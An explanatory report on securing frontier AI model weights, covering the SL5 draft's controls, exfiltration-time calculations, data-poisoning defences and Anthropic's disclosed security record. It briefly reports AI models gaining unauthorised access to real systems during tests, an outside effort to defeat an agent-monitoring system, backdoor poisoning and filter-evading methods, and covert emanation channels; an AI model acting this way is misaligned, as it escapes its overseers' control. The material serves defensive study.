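All work on covered models takes place on what the draft calls the SL5 Network. This network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links.

This network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights of covered models. These systems train, fine-tune and run the models, or let researchers study their internal workings. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. The draft prohibits interactive coding environments there, so a researcher can't change a line of code and immediately rerun the program.

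To keep research moving, the draft allows most experiments to run outside the enclaves. For example, if a covered model proposes a better way to filter training data, it sends a short plan out of the enclave to the wider SL5 Network, where a less capable model writes the code and runs it on an isolated machine with few privileges. That code doesn't need a full human review. If the idea works and the lab wants to use it on the covered model, the code must be tested and signed before it enters the enclave.

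The SL5 Network has no systems open to the public, so a lab can't use it to serve a covered model to customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate kind of facility for running finished models at SL5. It relies on strict partitions, data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction) and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification). RAND believes such centres can be built with proven technology. But their software is fixed, and connections and physical access are limited, which would make them a poor fit for a popular chatbot. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

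The draft requires traffic between sites on the SL5 Network to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. An intelligence service that secretly knows of a flaw in one device would find only data encrypted by the other. Requiring different suppliers doesn't by itself prevent both from using the same faulty chip or software library, which would weaken the protection.

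Traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the secure area must also run through hardened conduit or alarmed cable, even if it is encrypted. US government rules for classified rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic, so the draft is stricter on this point than the rules it is modeled on.

### How long would a theft take?

Hardware limits how fast data can leave each Weight Enclave, so the limit should hold even if an intruder controls the enclave's software undetected. The draft lists this measure under SC-7(10).

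A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to copy it out is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection. If the thief can first compress each parameter to four bits, the file size and the copying time both fall to a quarter.

| Outbound limit | Time at two bytes per parameter | Time at four bits per parameter |
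|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

At 10 gigabits a second, an attacker could copy the weights out in about half an hour, before an analyst had time to respond to the first alert. At 1 megabit a second, the copy would take about six months, which gives the lab longer to notice. But the assumed attacker is prepared to work for years and could wait that long. The limit makes theft infeasible only if the lab also detects unusual traffic, or if the model is no longer worth stealing by the time the copy is complete.

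These times assume that the thief has the whole connection. If the lab's own work uses 90% of the capacity and the thief can use only the remaining 10%, 185 days become about five years. But a lab may keep the same model in several enclaves. A thief inside five of them could take a different fifth of the weights from each and finish in 37 days. A lab therefore has to consider the combined capacity of all its enclaves when it sets the limit for each one.

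Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to calibrate the limit to the size of the model and their own threat model. They give no number and list the right threshold as an open question. One difficulty is that the limit also restricts legitimate work. A limit of one megabit per second would allow about 20,000 words of plain English each second, which a thousand copies of a model would use up if each wrote 20 words a second.

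The draft suggests ways to send less data out of the enclave, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave. The approach depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs the lab needs to send out. If they aren't, the lab would need other controls.

### What the bandwidth limit does not stop

A limit on network traffic does not stop a person from carrying out a storage drive. The draft requires drives for large transfers between enclaves, with encryption and physical safeguards. But the limit would not stop someone from sending out the encryption key, because a 256-bit key would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a millisecond.

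Algorithmic insights also pass through easily. Ten pages of plain text describing a training method take up about 30 kilobytes, which can be sent in about a quarter of a second at the same speed. To protect these insights, a lab needs the draft's restrictions on people and rooms more than its restrictions on traffic.

The outbound limit reduces how many of the model's outputs an attacker can collect for distillation, but it applies equally to ordinary answers and those requested to train a copy. It also does not prevent sabotage, because the harmful data travels inwards.

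### Training at several sites

The bandwidth limit conflicts with training one model across several sites, which companies increasingly do. Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Sites that train a model together must constantly exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself.

Two sites that exchanged a full set of the 2-terabyte model's weights once a day would need a connection of about 185 megabits a second. A thief who could use that connection could also take the model in a day. Compressing the updates would reduce the speed the sites need, but a thief could also compress the stolen weights.

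The draft's alternative is to send encrypted drives by courier. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which sites run reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) separately and synchronise once a day by drive. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule, or may have to work very differently from today.

The SL5 Task Force lists this as an open question because the rule depends on an unresolved technical issue, whether several encryption devices in a row could secure a long-distance link against a state. If they could, labs might not need the drives. The web edition of the task force's *Open Questions* invites security analysis of such links and new ideas for training without them.

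### Rooms built to keep secrets

Every device and workstation connected to the SL5 Network must be in a "Red Zone" built to selected rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The US government uses ICD 705 for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure that prevents conversations from being overheard. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague, and may not bring in wireless devices.

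The draft also requires shielding against emanations, which ordinary data centre standards tend to neglect. Within a Weight Enclave, the racks that process covered models need their own shielding, which must reduce signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, across a wide range of frequencies. The shielding is meant to stop side-channel attacks and to prevent an advanced AI model from communicating secretly by varying its machine's emanations. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the full 100 decibels is necessary.

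How much of ICD 705 applies depends on what the lab wants to prevent. A lab concerned only with the theft of weights and keys could adopt fewer of the requirements than one that also fears sabotage or the loss of research ideas.

### Accelerators that do not trust their servers

The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that protect themselves from the server they are installed in. An accelerator normally depends on the server's main processor for data and code, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory.

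Before the accelerator receives any data, it proves its identity and firmware version with a key built into the hardware, a process called remote attestation. When encrypted weights arrive, it blocks the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It encrypts the results before restoring access, and encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators. Tamper protection has to cover the parts of the chip where data must be unencrypted for the calculation, and may erase the data when it detects an attack.

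According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products do not meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for example, memory isolation and code verification still depend on a protected area of the server's processor. Commercial designs are also not meant to withstand physical attacks.

Signed code does not solve the problem by itself, because an intruder might take several small operations that the lab has approved and run them in an order that leaks the weights. The draft describes two possible defences. An accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the lab could combine operations into larger units and verify that these can't leak data, which would not require the chip maker's help but could make the software harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether either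 method is practical for training and the other work a lab does.

Chip makers have to include such features before they finalise a design, so labs need to ask for them years ahead. The draft tells labs to write the features into their purchase contracts and to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. Since a lab has few suppliers to choose from, its contract may influence them less than the draft assumes.

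### Five tiers of staff

The draft sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by the access it gives to covered models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and monitors people more closely at each higher level.

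| Level | What staff must accept |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel and working under dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for people in charge of weights, and restrictions after they leave |

Only people at SenL-5, the highest level, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone at SenL-5 must continuously supervise everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting engineers. Machines in a very large cluster break down every day, so a lab would need many people at SenL-5 to supervise repairs, but each additional person at that level is another potential recruit for a foreign intelligence service.

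The requirements are much stricter than ISO/IEC 27001's screening control, but a private company can't search intelligence files or consult foreign governments. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but say it is an open question whether it is strong enough. Labs may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. They also have to work out how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring is legal in states such as California and Illinois.

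Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that covers staff security as well as hardware, software and buildings. A lab that followed the draft alone would have to rely on dual authorisation to limit what an unsuitable employee could do. According to the draft, this control matters a great deal when vetting is imperfect.

### Suppliers and poisoned data

For hardware, the draft largely refers labs to NIST SP 800-161, a general guide to supply-chain risk. Ten of the 43 controls are mostly instructions to apply that guide to a particular task. The tasks are demanding because a lab must look for counterfeit parts, inspect critical components with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, and investigate its suppliers' suppliers. It should also spread its purchases over several companies where the market allows.

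The SL5 draft treats data from outside the lab as a supply-chain risk. New data goes into a staging area physically separate from the lab's internal systems, where software screens it for poisoned training examples and hidden instructions. Flagged data goes into quarantine, and people review all of it or a sample. The lab records which version of the software screened each batch so it can rescan old data when detection improves.

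People review only the text that the software flags, so the protection depends on how much poisoned text the software misses. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words). They start from the experiment in which 250 malicious documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a hidden trigger. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much for enough to get through, which is about 287 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the training data. If the filter removes 99%, about 29 million tokens would be enough.

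The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a much larger model, and that the filter never discards good data. But a stricter filter discards more good data, and the model performs worse as a result. Better filtering software may not solve the problem either. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, a poisoning method whose examples a language model failed to filter out even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

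Thiergart and colleagues agree that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft therefore requires labs to isolate outside data and invest in research on detection, but that research may not succeed, so a lab could implement all 43 controls and still train on poisoned data.

### Protection against tampering

RAND's levels cover only theft. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance. The SL5 draft lists integrity as an objective and supports it with rules on signed code and incoming data, but it does not grade protection against tampering separately from protection against theft.

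Such a scale would need to rank attackers differently than RAND does. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminal gangs, who could earn more from stealing weights or from ransomware than from altering a model. They consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Terrorist groups have few resources, but they can put malicious text on public websites without breaking into anything.

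Some protections against tampering are simple. A lab can calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the finished weights and regularly compare it with the hash of the model it is running. If someone has swapped in an altered version, the hashes will differ. The lab can also require several people to approve each deployment and keep its training data on storage that nobody can overwrite.

The weights change at every step of training, so there is no fixed version to compare with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the weights, data and settings at each step so that investigators can reconstruct what happened, but they expect this to need an impractical amount of storage. For the 2-terabyte model, saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. It would also create 100,000 more copies that the lab would have to protect from theft. Banerjee and Aarne think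 training runs that auditors can repeat exactly are promising but need more research.

A lab can test its data filters by planting known malicious samples and checking whether the filters catch them. It can also divide work on the filters between teams, so that no employee knows how to evade all of them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this division slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system.

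Since none of these methods can prove that a model is free of tampering, they also recommend AI control, which means running a model under restrictions in case it is compromised. The restrictions closely resemble those US agencies recommended in October 2026 for labs' own agents. The SL5 draft counts a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) as a kind of insider, but leaves specific defences to a later version.

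### The same catalogue, used differently

Thiergart and colleagues built on SP 800-53 partly because high-security organisations already use it, and partly because labs that follow it can immediately see what SL5 adds. They reproduce NIST's wording for nearly every control, then fill in some of the values it leaves open and add guidance. Their strictest demands are therefore versions of controls that any organisation could have chosen from SP 800-53.

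| Control | What the general catalogue requires | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10), exfiltration | Prevent it, and test the prevention at a chosen interval | A hardware limit on all data leaving a Weight Enclave |
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two people approve actions the organisation chooses | One of them must be at SenL-5 for operations on weights |
| SC-29, diversity | Use varied technology for chosen components | Two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites |
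| PE-2(3), unescorted access | Restrict it to people with a chosen kind of authorisation | SenL-5 only, with two people present |
| CM-7(5), authorised software | Block all programs except those on a chosen list | Only tested and signed code in enclaves, and no interactive coding |

A general catalogue differs from a standard for frontier labs mainly in leaving open how each control is applied, which is why the middle column says "chosen". A hospital and a lab can both implement SC-7(10), and the hospital may reasonably decide that email-scanning software is enough. NIST's own outline for predictive AI applies the control only after training. The SL5 Task Force planned for an attacker with $1 billion, and applied the same control to training with a limit that software can't override.

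RAND's SL3 standard shows that a standard can target specific attackers without requiring extreme measures. RAND chose criminals and insiders, so it could select controls that a lab might introduce within a year. A lab that knows which attackers a standard is meant to stop can also judge when it needs a stronger one, and neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor the CSF makes that easy.

The SL5 draft still lets the lab make some of the decisions that weaken the general standards. The lab decides which models are covered, how fast data may leave an enclave and how often to test for exfiltration. Its own chief security officer or site security manager may certify that a Red Zone meets the rules, whereas government officials certify classified rooms. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. On this point the draft requires less than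 ISO/IEC 27001 certification, which at least involves an outside auditor.

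## How well are the leading labs protected today?

RAND's levels make it possible to rate a lab's protection, but the labs publish little of the information an outsider would need to do so. Anthropic has disclosed more than most, in risk reports it now issues every few months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The public evidence is therefore mostly about Anthropic, but the problems it has admitted do not show that it is less secure than companies that have disclosed less.

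### "Broadly" aligned with the general standards

Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that it had "attempted to broadly align" the security programme for its most capable models with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, and had extended these to cover risks to model weights.

A lab's claim that it aligns with a security framework is weaker evidence than a certificate, because no auditor has to confirm it. Even a certificate would be little evidence that the lab's model weights are protected from theft unless its scope included research and training.

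Anthropic's extension names attackers, which the general standards don't do. Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its most capable models have ASL-3 protection. The February report lists which attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop and which it isn't.

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover it? | RAND level for a comparable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Yes | SL3 or lower |
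| Insiders with no access to systems that process weights | Yes | SL3 |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No | SL3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to develop novel zero-day attacks | No | SL4 or SL5 |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | SL4 or SL5 |

ASL-3 and SL3 are easily confused, but they differ on insiders. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats ASL-3 is meant to stop, and defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, it would cover an engineer who used a method as simple as Linwei Ding's, who copied Google's files to his personal cloud account, if the engineer's job gave him access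 to those systems.

The February report also lists ten notable controls:

- Four make stolen credentials less useful. Staff log in with hardware keys, only approved devices can reach systems that hold weights, privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations.
- Three make the weights harder to copy. A second employee must approve access, the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, and cloud settings prevent anyone from saving weights outside Anthropic's security perimeter.
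- Two limit what an intruder can do on a compromised machine. Employee devices run only approved software, and Anthropic separates more sensitive parts of its network from less sensitive ones.
- One is central monitoring, which automatically flags unusual activity.

These controls are a sensible choice for the attackers that ASL-3 covers. The login controls guard against the access criminals usually gain by tricking staff. They do much less against an employee who logs in legitimately, so Anthropic would rely mainly on the second approval, the speed limit and the monitoring to deal with that threat.

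Outsiders can't judge how strong these controls are, because Anthropic does not publish the settings. The limit on data transfer speed could delay a theft by minutes or by months, depending on the number, which Anthropic has a good reason to keep from attackers.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, the appendix on weight security lists ten controls that match those in February. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them, but it redacted the caveats and did not identify the six controls. Readers therefore cannot tell how serious the limitations are.

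In the August report Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers. It expects the task to get harder for three reasons:

- New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies in quality, which gives attackers more places to look.
- AI models improve faster than defences do, so attackers who use the models gain ground.
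- As Anthropic closes other ways to misuse or imitate its models, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

One of those other ways is distillation. rud.is reports that Anthropic tested its defences by training models on transcripts of its own products, and that the defences clearly reduced what a copy could learn about coding and cyberattacks. The results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them.

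### What the labs' own frameworks promise

A lab usually sets out how it intends to defend against states in its frontier safety framework, a document that describes the tests and protections it plans as its models become more capable. At least 12 companies had such a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them, as Anthropic has done several times.

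Anthropic built the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), around conditional commitments in September 2023. If a model passed a certain level of capability, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft of the weights. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

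Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. The table shows what version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains on security.

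| What AI models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protection | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider range of uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
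| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research projects, and central records of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive |

Anthropic recommends security against well-resourced attackers once models can replace rare weapons experts, but the minimum it sets for itself at that point is still ASL-3, which doesn't cover attacks by states. It may do more than the minimum. Some of its other commitments apply only if it is confident that its competitors are following the recommendations too.

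The recommendation of SL4 depends on the thresholds, so their wording matters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The threshold is now models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might significantly help such people but judged that the models had not reached the new threshold. Anthropic's own advice would therefore call for something like SL4 later than it would have under the old wording.

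thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter on AI, objects that the company now promises little more than a good argument for safety, and decides for itself whether an argument is good. The objection resembles the complaint that a lab can accept its own residual risk under ISO/IEC 27001. Anthropic partly agrees, since it writes in the policy that the best solution would be for third parties to judge such arguments. In exchange for the firmer commitments, the public got the Risk Reports, which the same newsletter later praised for revealing alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

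### The roadmap

Anthropic keeps its security goals with deadlines in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026. The company will grade itself publicly on these goals, but according to the RSP, they are not hard commitments. The main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to this effort because it is building more data centres of its own.

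The roadmap also describes Anthropic's work on isolated networks, which RAND and the SL5 Task Force consider essential at the highest security level. In April, Anthropic selected two ambitious research projects, including a mock research environment with extreme security. In May, it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements, and wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype and run workloads in it to measure the loss of productivity, but had not focused on the physical security that isolated networks would also need.

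Anthropic plans to put some systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future", and has begun to introduce controls from the project into its real systems. This is progress, but a prototype that tests researchers' productivity does not protect the weights the company holds today.

Anthropic's planned security improvements may also come too late. The company considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target for its broadest security goal is July. If the capability arrives in early 2027 and the improvements are on schedule, Anthropic could have models for which it recommends SL4 for several months before it finishes the improvements.

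### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic claims that under ASL-3 its weights are "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Critics have disputed whether this is true and which attackers it leaves out. The disagreement is mainly about the staff of cloud providers.

Anthropic offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so their weights are stored on machines that other companies own. Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models. Some employees of the three cloud companies can physically reach the machines, and some may be able to administer them. If these employees count as sophisticated insiders, ASL-3 does not cover theft by them.

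In an online exchange about the earlier version of the standard, one critic argued that the exclusion could apply to hundreds of people outside Anthropic, including top executives of the cloud companies, who had the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. The critic later conceded that the number might be only in the tens, depending on whom Anthropic considers authorised. In the critic's view, readers of the policy would expect "insider" to mean someone who works for the lab and would not realise that it might include a competitor's management.

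A participant speaking for Anthropic's side replied that the company did aim to stop partner organisations' employees who had physical access to machines but no authorised access to the weights. The participant had the impression that Anthropic met both the letter and the spirit of the standard, but said that the decision was up to others and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. They added that Anthropic would still treat theft by an excluded attacker as a security incident. The critic doubted that Anthropic could stop the partners' staff but had no way to find out.

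The published definition is ambiguous. In the February report, it refers to access to "systems that process model weights". A technician with a standing right to work on a cloud provider's servers arguably has that access, even without authorisation to read the weights. On the narrower reading from Anthropic's side, the same technician is an attacker whom ASL-3 should stop. The two readings require quite different security measures. Stopping the technician would require something like confidential computing, or at least strong evidence that the provider supervises its own staff.

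Cloud providers commonly hold certificates under the general standards, and a lab that follows ISO/IEC 27001 has to consider its suppliers. But a provider's certificate would describe the risks that the provider had identified and accepted, which may not include the risk that its own managers want a customer's model.

It has also become harder to say what would violate the RSP. Earlier versions listed the required controls, which a critic could in principle have checked one by one. Anthropic found the lists "overly rigid" and dropped them. The standard now consists mainly of aims, and a company can fall short of an aim for some time before anyone can show that it has broken a commitment.

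### The December 2026 account

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, in the *Hindustan Times*, summarises the *Financial Times* article. One of the experts it quotes is Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has looked into how both companies handle security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what they would need against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security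 adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required companies and governments to keep working together. Anthropic did not dispute the rating in the response Gupta reports.

Rosen is a named expert with relevant experience, so the account carries more weight than it would with only the two anonymous sources. She also has a position in the debate, though that does not make her assessment wrong. 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese summary of the article, notes that she is now head of research at IAPS, which argues that private labs are likely to underinvest in security.

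If a lab is "at or just below SL3", it should be able to stop most criminal syndicates and most insiders if it has reached SL3, but may not reliably stop either if it is just below. Gupta's summary, that the companies' protections can deter criminals but perhaps not states, fits a lab at SL3 better than one just below it. It would also help to know whether the assessors used RAND's 2024 benchmarks or its more detailed SL3 standard of August 2026, because a company could look better against one than the other.

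Anthropic's own documents make Rosen's judgement plausible, at least for Anthropic. SL3 covers attacks by insiders with access to the weights, and Anthropic says its protections are not designed to stop them. Because these insiders are one of the two main kinds of attacker at SL3, Anthropic is unlikely to fully meet that level, however well it protects against the other kind. In its August report, Anthropic also agrees with the article's larger point that the company cannot yet keep out the most capable states.

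An earlier estimate suggests that the industry as a whole was in a similar position. In *Security*, a talk dated 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart judged that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced labs might be starting on SL4 measures and that some labs were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and works with the labs, but she called this her own estimate and noted that no lab publishes its level. She also said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's benchmark forbids this from SL2 upwards, so a lab that did it would not have finished SL2.

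If both accounts are right, OpenAI and Anthropic improved by at most about one level in the 18 months between the accounts, unless they were already ahead of most other labs in 2025. This comparison is too rough to measure progress, because different people made the two judgements and neither published a method. But neither account suggests that any lab was close to SL5, and by late 2026 the models were far more valuable to a thief.

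In the same week as the *Financial Times* article, the NSA warned about discoveries at AI labs that could weaken widely used encryption. According to 聯合新聞網, the agency said that an adversary who stole the discoveries or made them independently could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. The joint statement from US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Such a mathematical method is as hard to contain as the algorithmic insights that RAND studied, and limits on transfer speed designed to protect model weights would not prevent it from leaking.

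### The failure at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors

Labs pay outside companies to provide people who rate and correct their models' answers. In April 2026, after an outside tip about some of these vendors, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They then used models unrelated to their assigned work.

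One of the exposed models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable at the time. The Next Web reports that the contractors' way in stayed open for several weeks, and that for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core network.

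Because the weights were behind an interface, the contractors could use the model but not copy it, and Anthropic was able to cut off their access. Anthropic responded quickly, but its response depended on someone outside the company noticing. An intelligence service that found the same flaw would presumably have used it more quietly.

Anthropic's August report describes a much larger failure on its platforms for human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the biological filters for all their traffic. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting also stopped the logging of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer.

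Anthropic later had another model search the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tested the models' limits. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap caused real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short, and help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained contact.

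Anthropic let its vendors screen their own workers, though many vendors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at a vendor. RAND's experts thought that almost no one but a state could get an agent hired as a lab employee, but attackers have a much easier way in when a lab gives tens of thousands of outside workers access to its models.

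### Would the general standards have covered it?

The general standards already contain a control for almost everything that went wrong at the vendors.

| What went wrong | Relevant control | What the company still had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a platform exposed an API key | Annex A controls on technical vulnerabilities and on protecting passwords and keys | How thoroughly to test a platform used by outside workers |
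| The key worked for models outside the contractors' assignments | Least privilege (AC-6 in SP 800-53) | Which models each vendor needed |
| Vendors screened their workers poorly | Annex A controls on screening and supplier agreements | How strict the screening had to be |
| One setting disabled both a filter and its records | Annex A controls on configuration and logging | Whether anyone would notice that the records had stopped |

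None of these measures is unusual or specific to AI. If Anthropic had restricted the key to the models that the contractors were meant to rate, they could not have used it to reach Mythos Preview. A routine test that sent a forbidden request through the vendor platform would have shown within a day that the filters were off. Neither step would have required the isolated networks or shielded rooms described in the SL5 draft.

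The general standards do not call for a filter against biological weapons. A company has to decide that it needs one, and then apply ordinary rules on configuration and records to keep it working. In this case Anthropic had taken the unusual step of adopting a filter but had not followed those rules.

The omission began with the risk assessment. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A lab that doesn't recognise a platform as a risk won't select controls for it. A good auditor might have asked who could use the platform and requested the records, but could easily have missed a single setting.

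This supports defenders of the general standards, who argue that most failures come from applying them badly. It also supports their critics, since a company with a large security budget and a strong interest in exactly this danger overlooked it for eleven months. Anthropic concluded that there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its February estimate of the risk that its models would help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, from very low to low.

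### What outsiders can check

Almost everything in the public record about Anthropic's security comes from Anthropic. The company removes sensitive details from its Risk Reports and its roadmap before publishing them. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can read the complete roadmap. Thousands of informed people could therefore notice a false claim, but they all have ties to Anthropic.

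thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust has the power to request an outside review of the Risk Report but did not use it in August. Anthropic did ask one of its own models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft with internal documents and messages. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that described the section it assessed as largely faithful but criticised parts of it, including the complete removal of an incident that, according to the review, Anthropic could have described in general terms. This kind of check may help catch mistakes, but it cannot replace an independent reviewer, because Anthropic built the model, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish the results.

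A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents on its internal network. rud.is reports that the tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to thezvi, none was as severe as weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. Outsiders would learn more from a comparable attempt to steal model weights, with a published summary of who tried, for how long and how far they got, than from a list of ten controls.

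Elected officials have had limited success in getting answers from labs by asking them directly. In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to the company, then sent a second letter listing the questions Anthropic had not fully answered. These included which period and models the review had covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

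## Should private labs be defended against states, and can they be?

According to the December 2026 account, OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. If that is right, neither can count on keeping out a foreign intelligence service. This is a failing only if a private company should have to keep one out and could do so.

### The argument for defence

The case for defending labs against states has four premises:

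1. Whoever copies the weights has the model's capabilities at once.
2. Nobody can undo the theft.
3. States want the weights and have the means to take them.
4. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

If all four are true, a lab that accepts the risk of theft by a state accepts it largely on other people's behalf. On this argument, the lab should not make that choice alone, and the most dangerous models need protection strong enough to stop a state.

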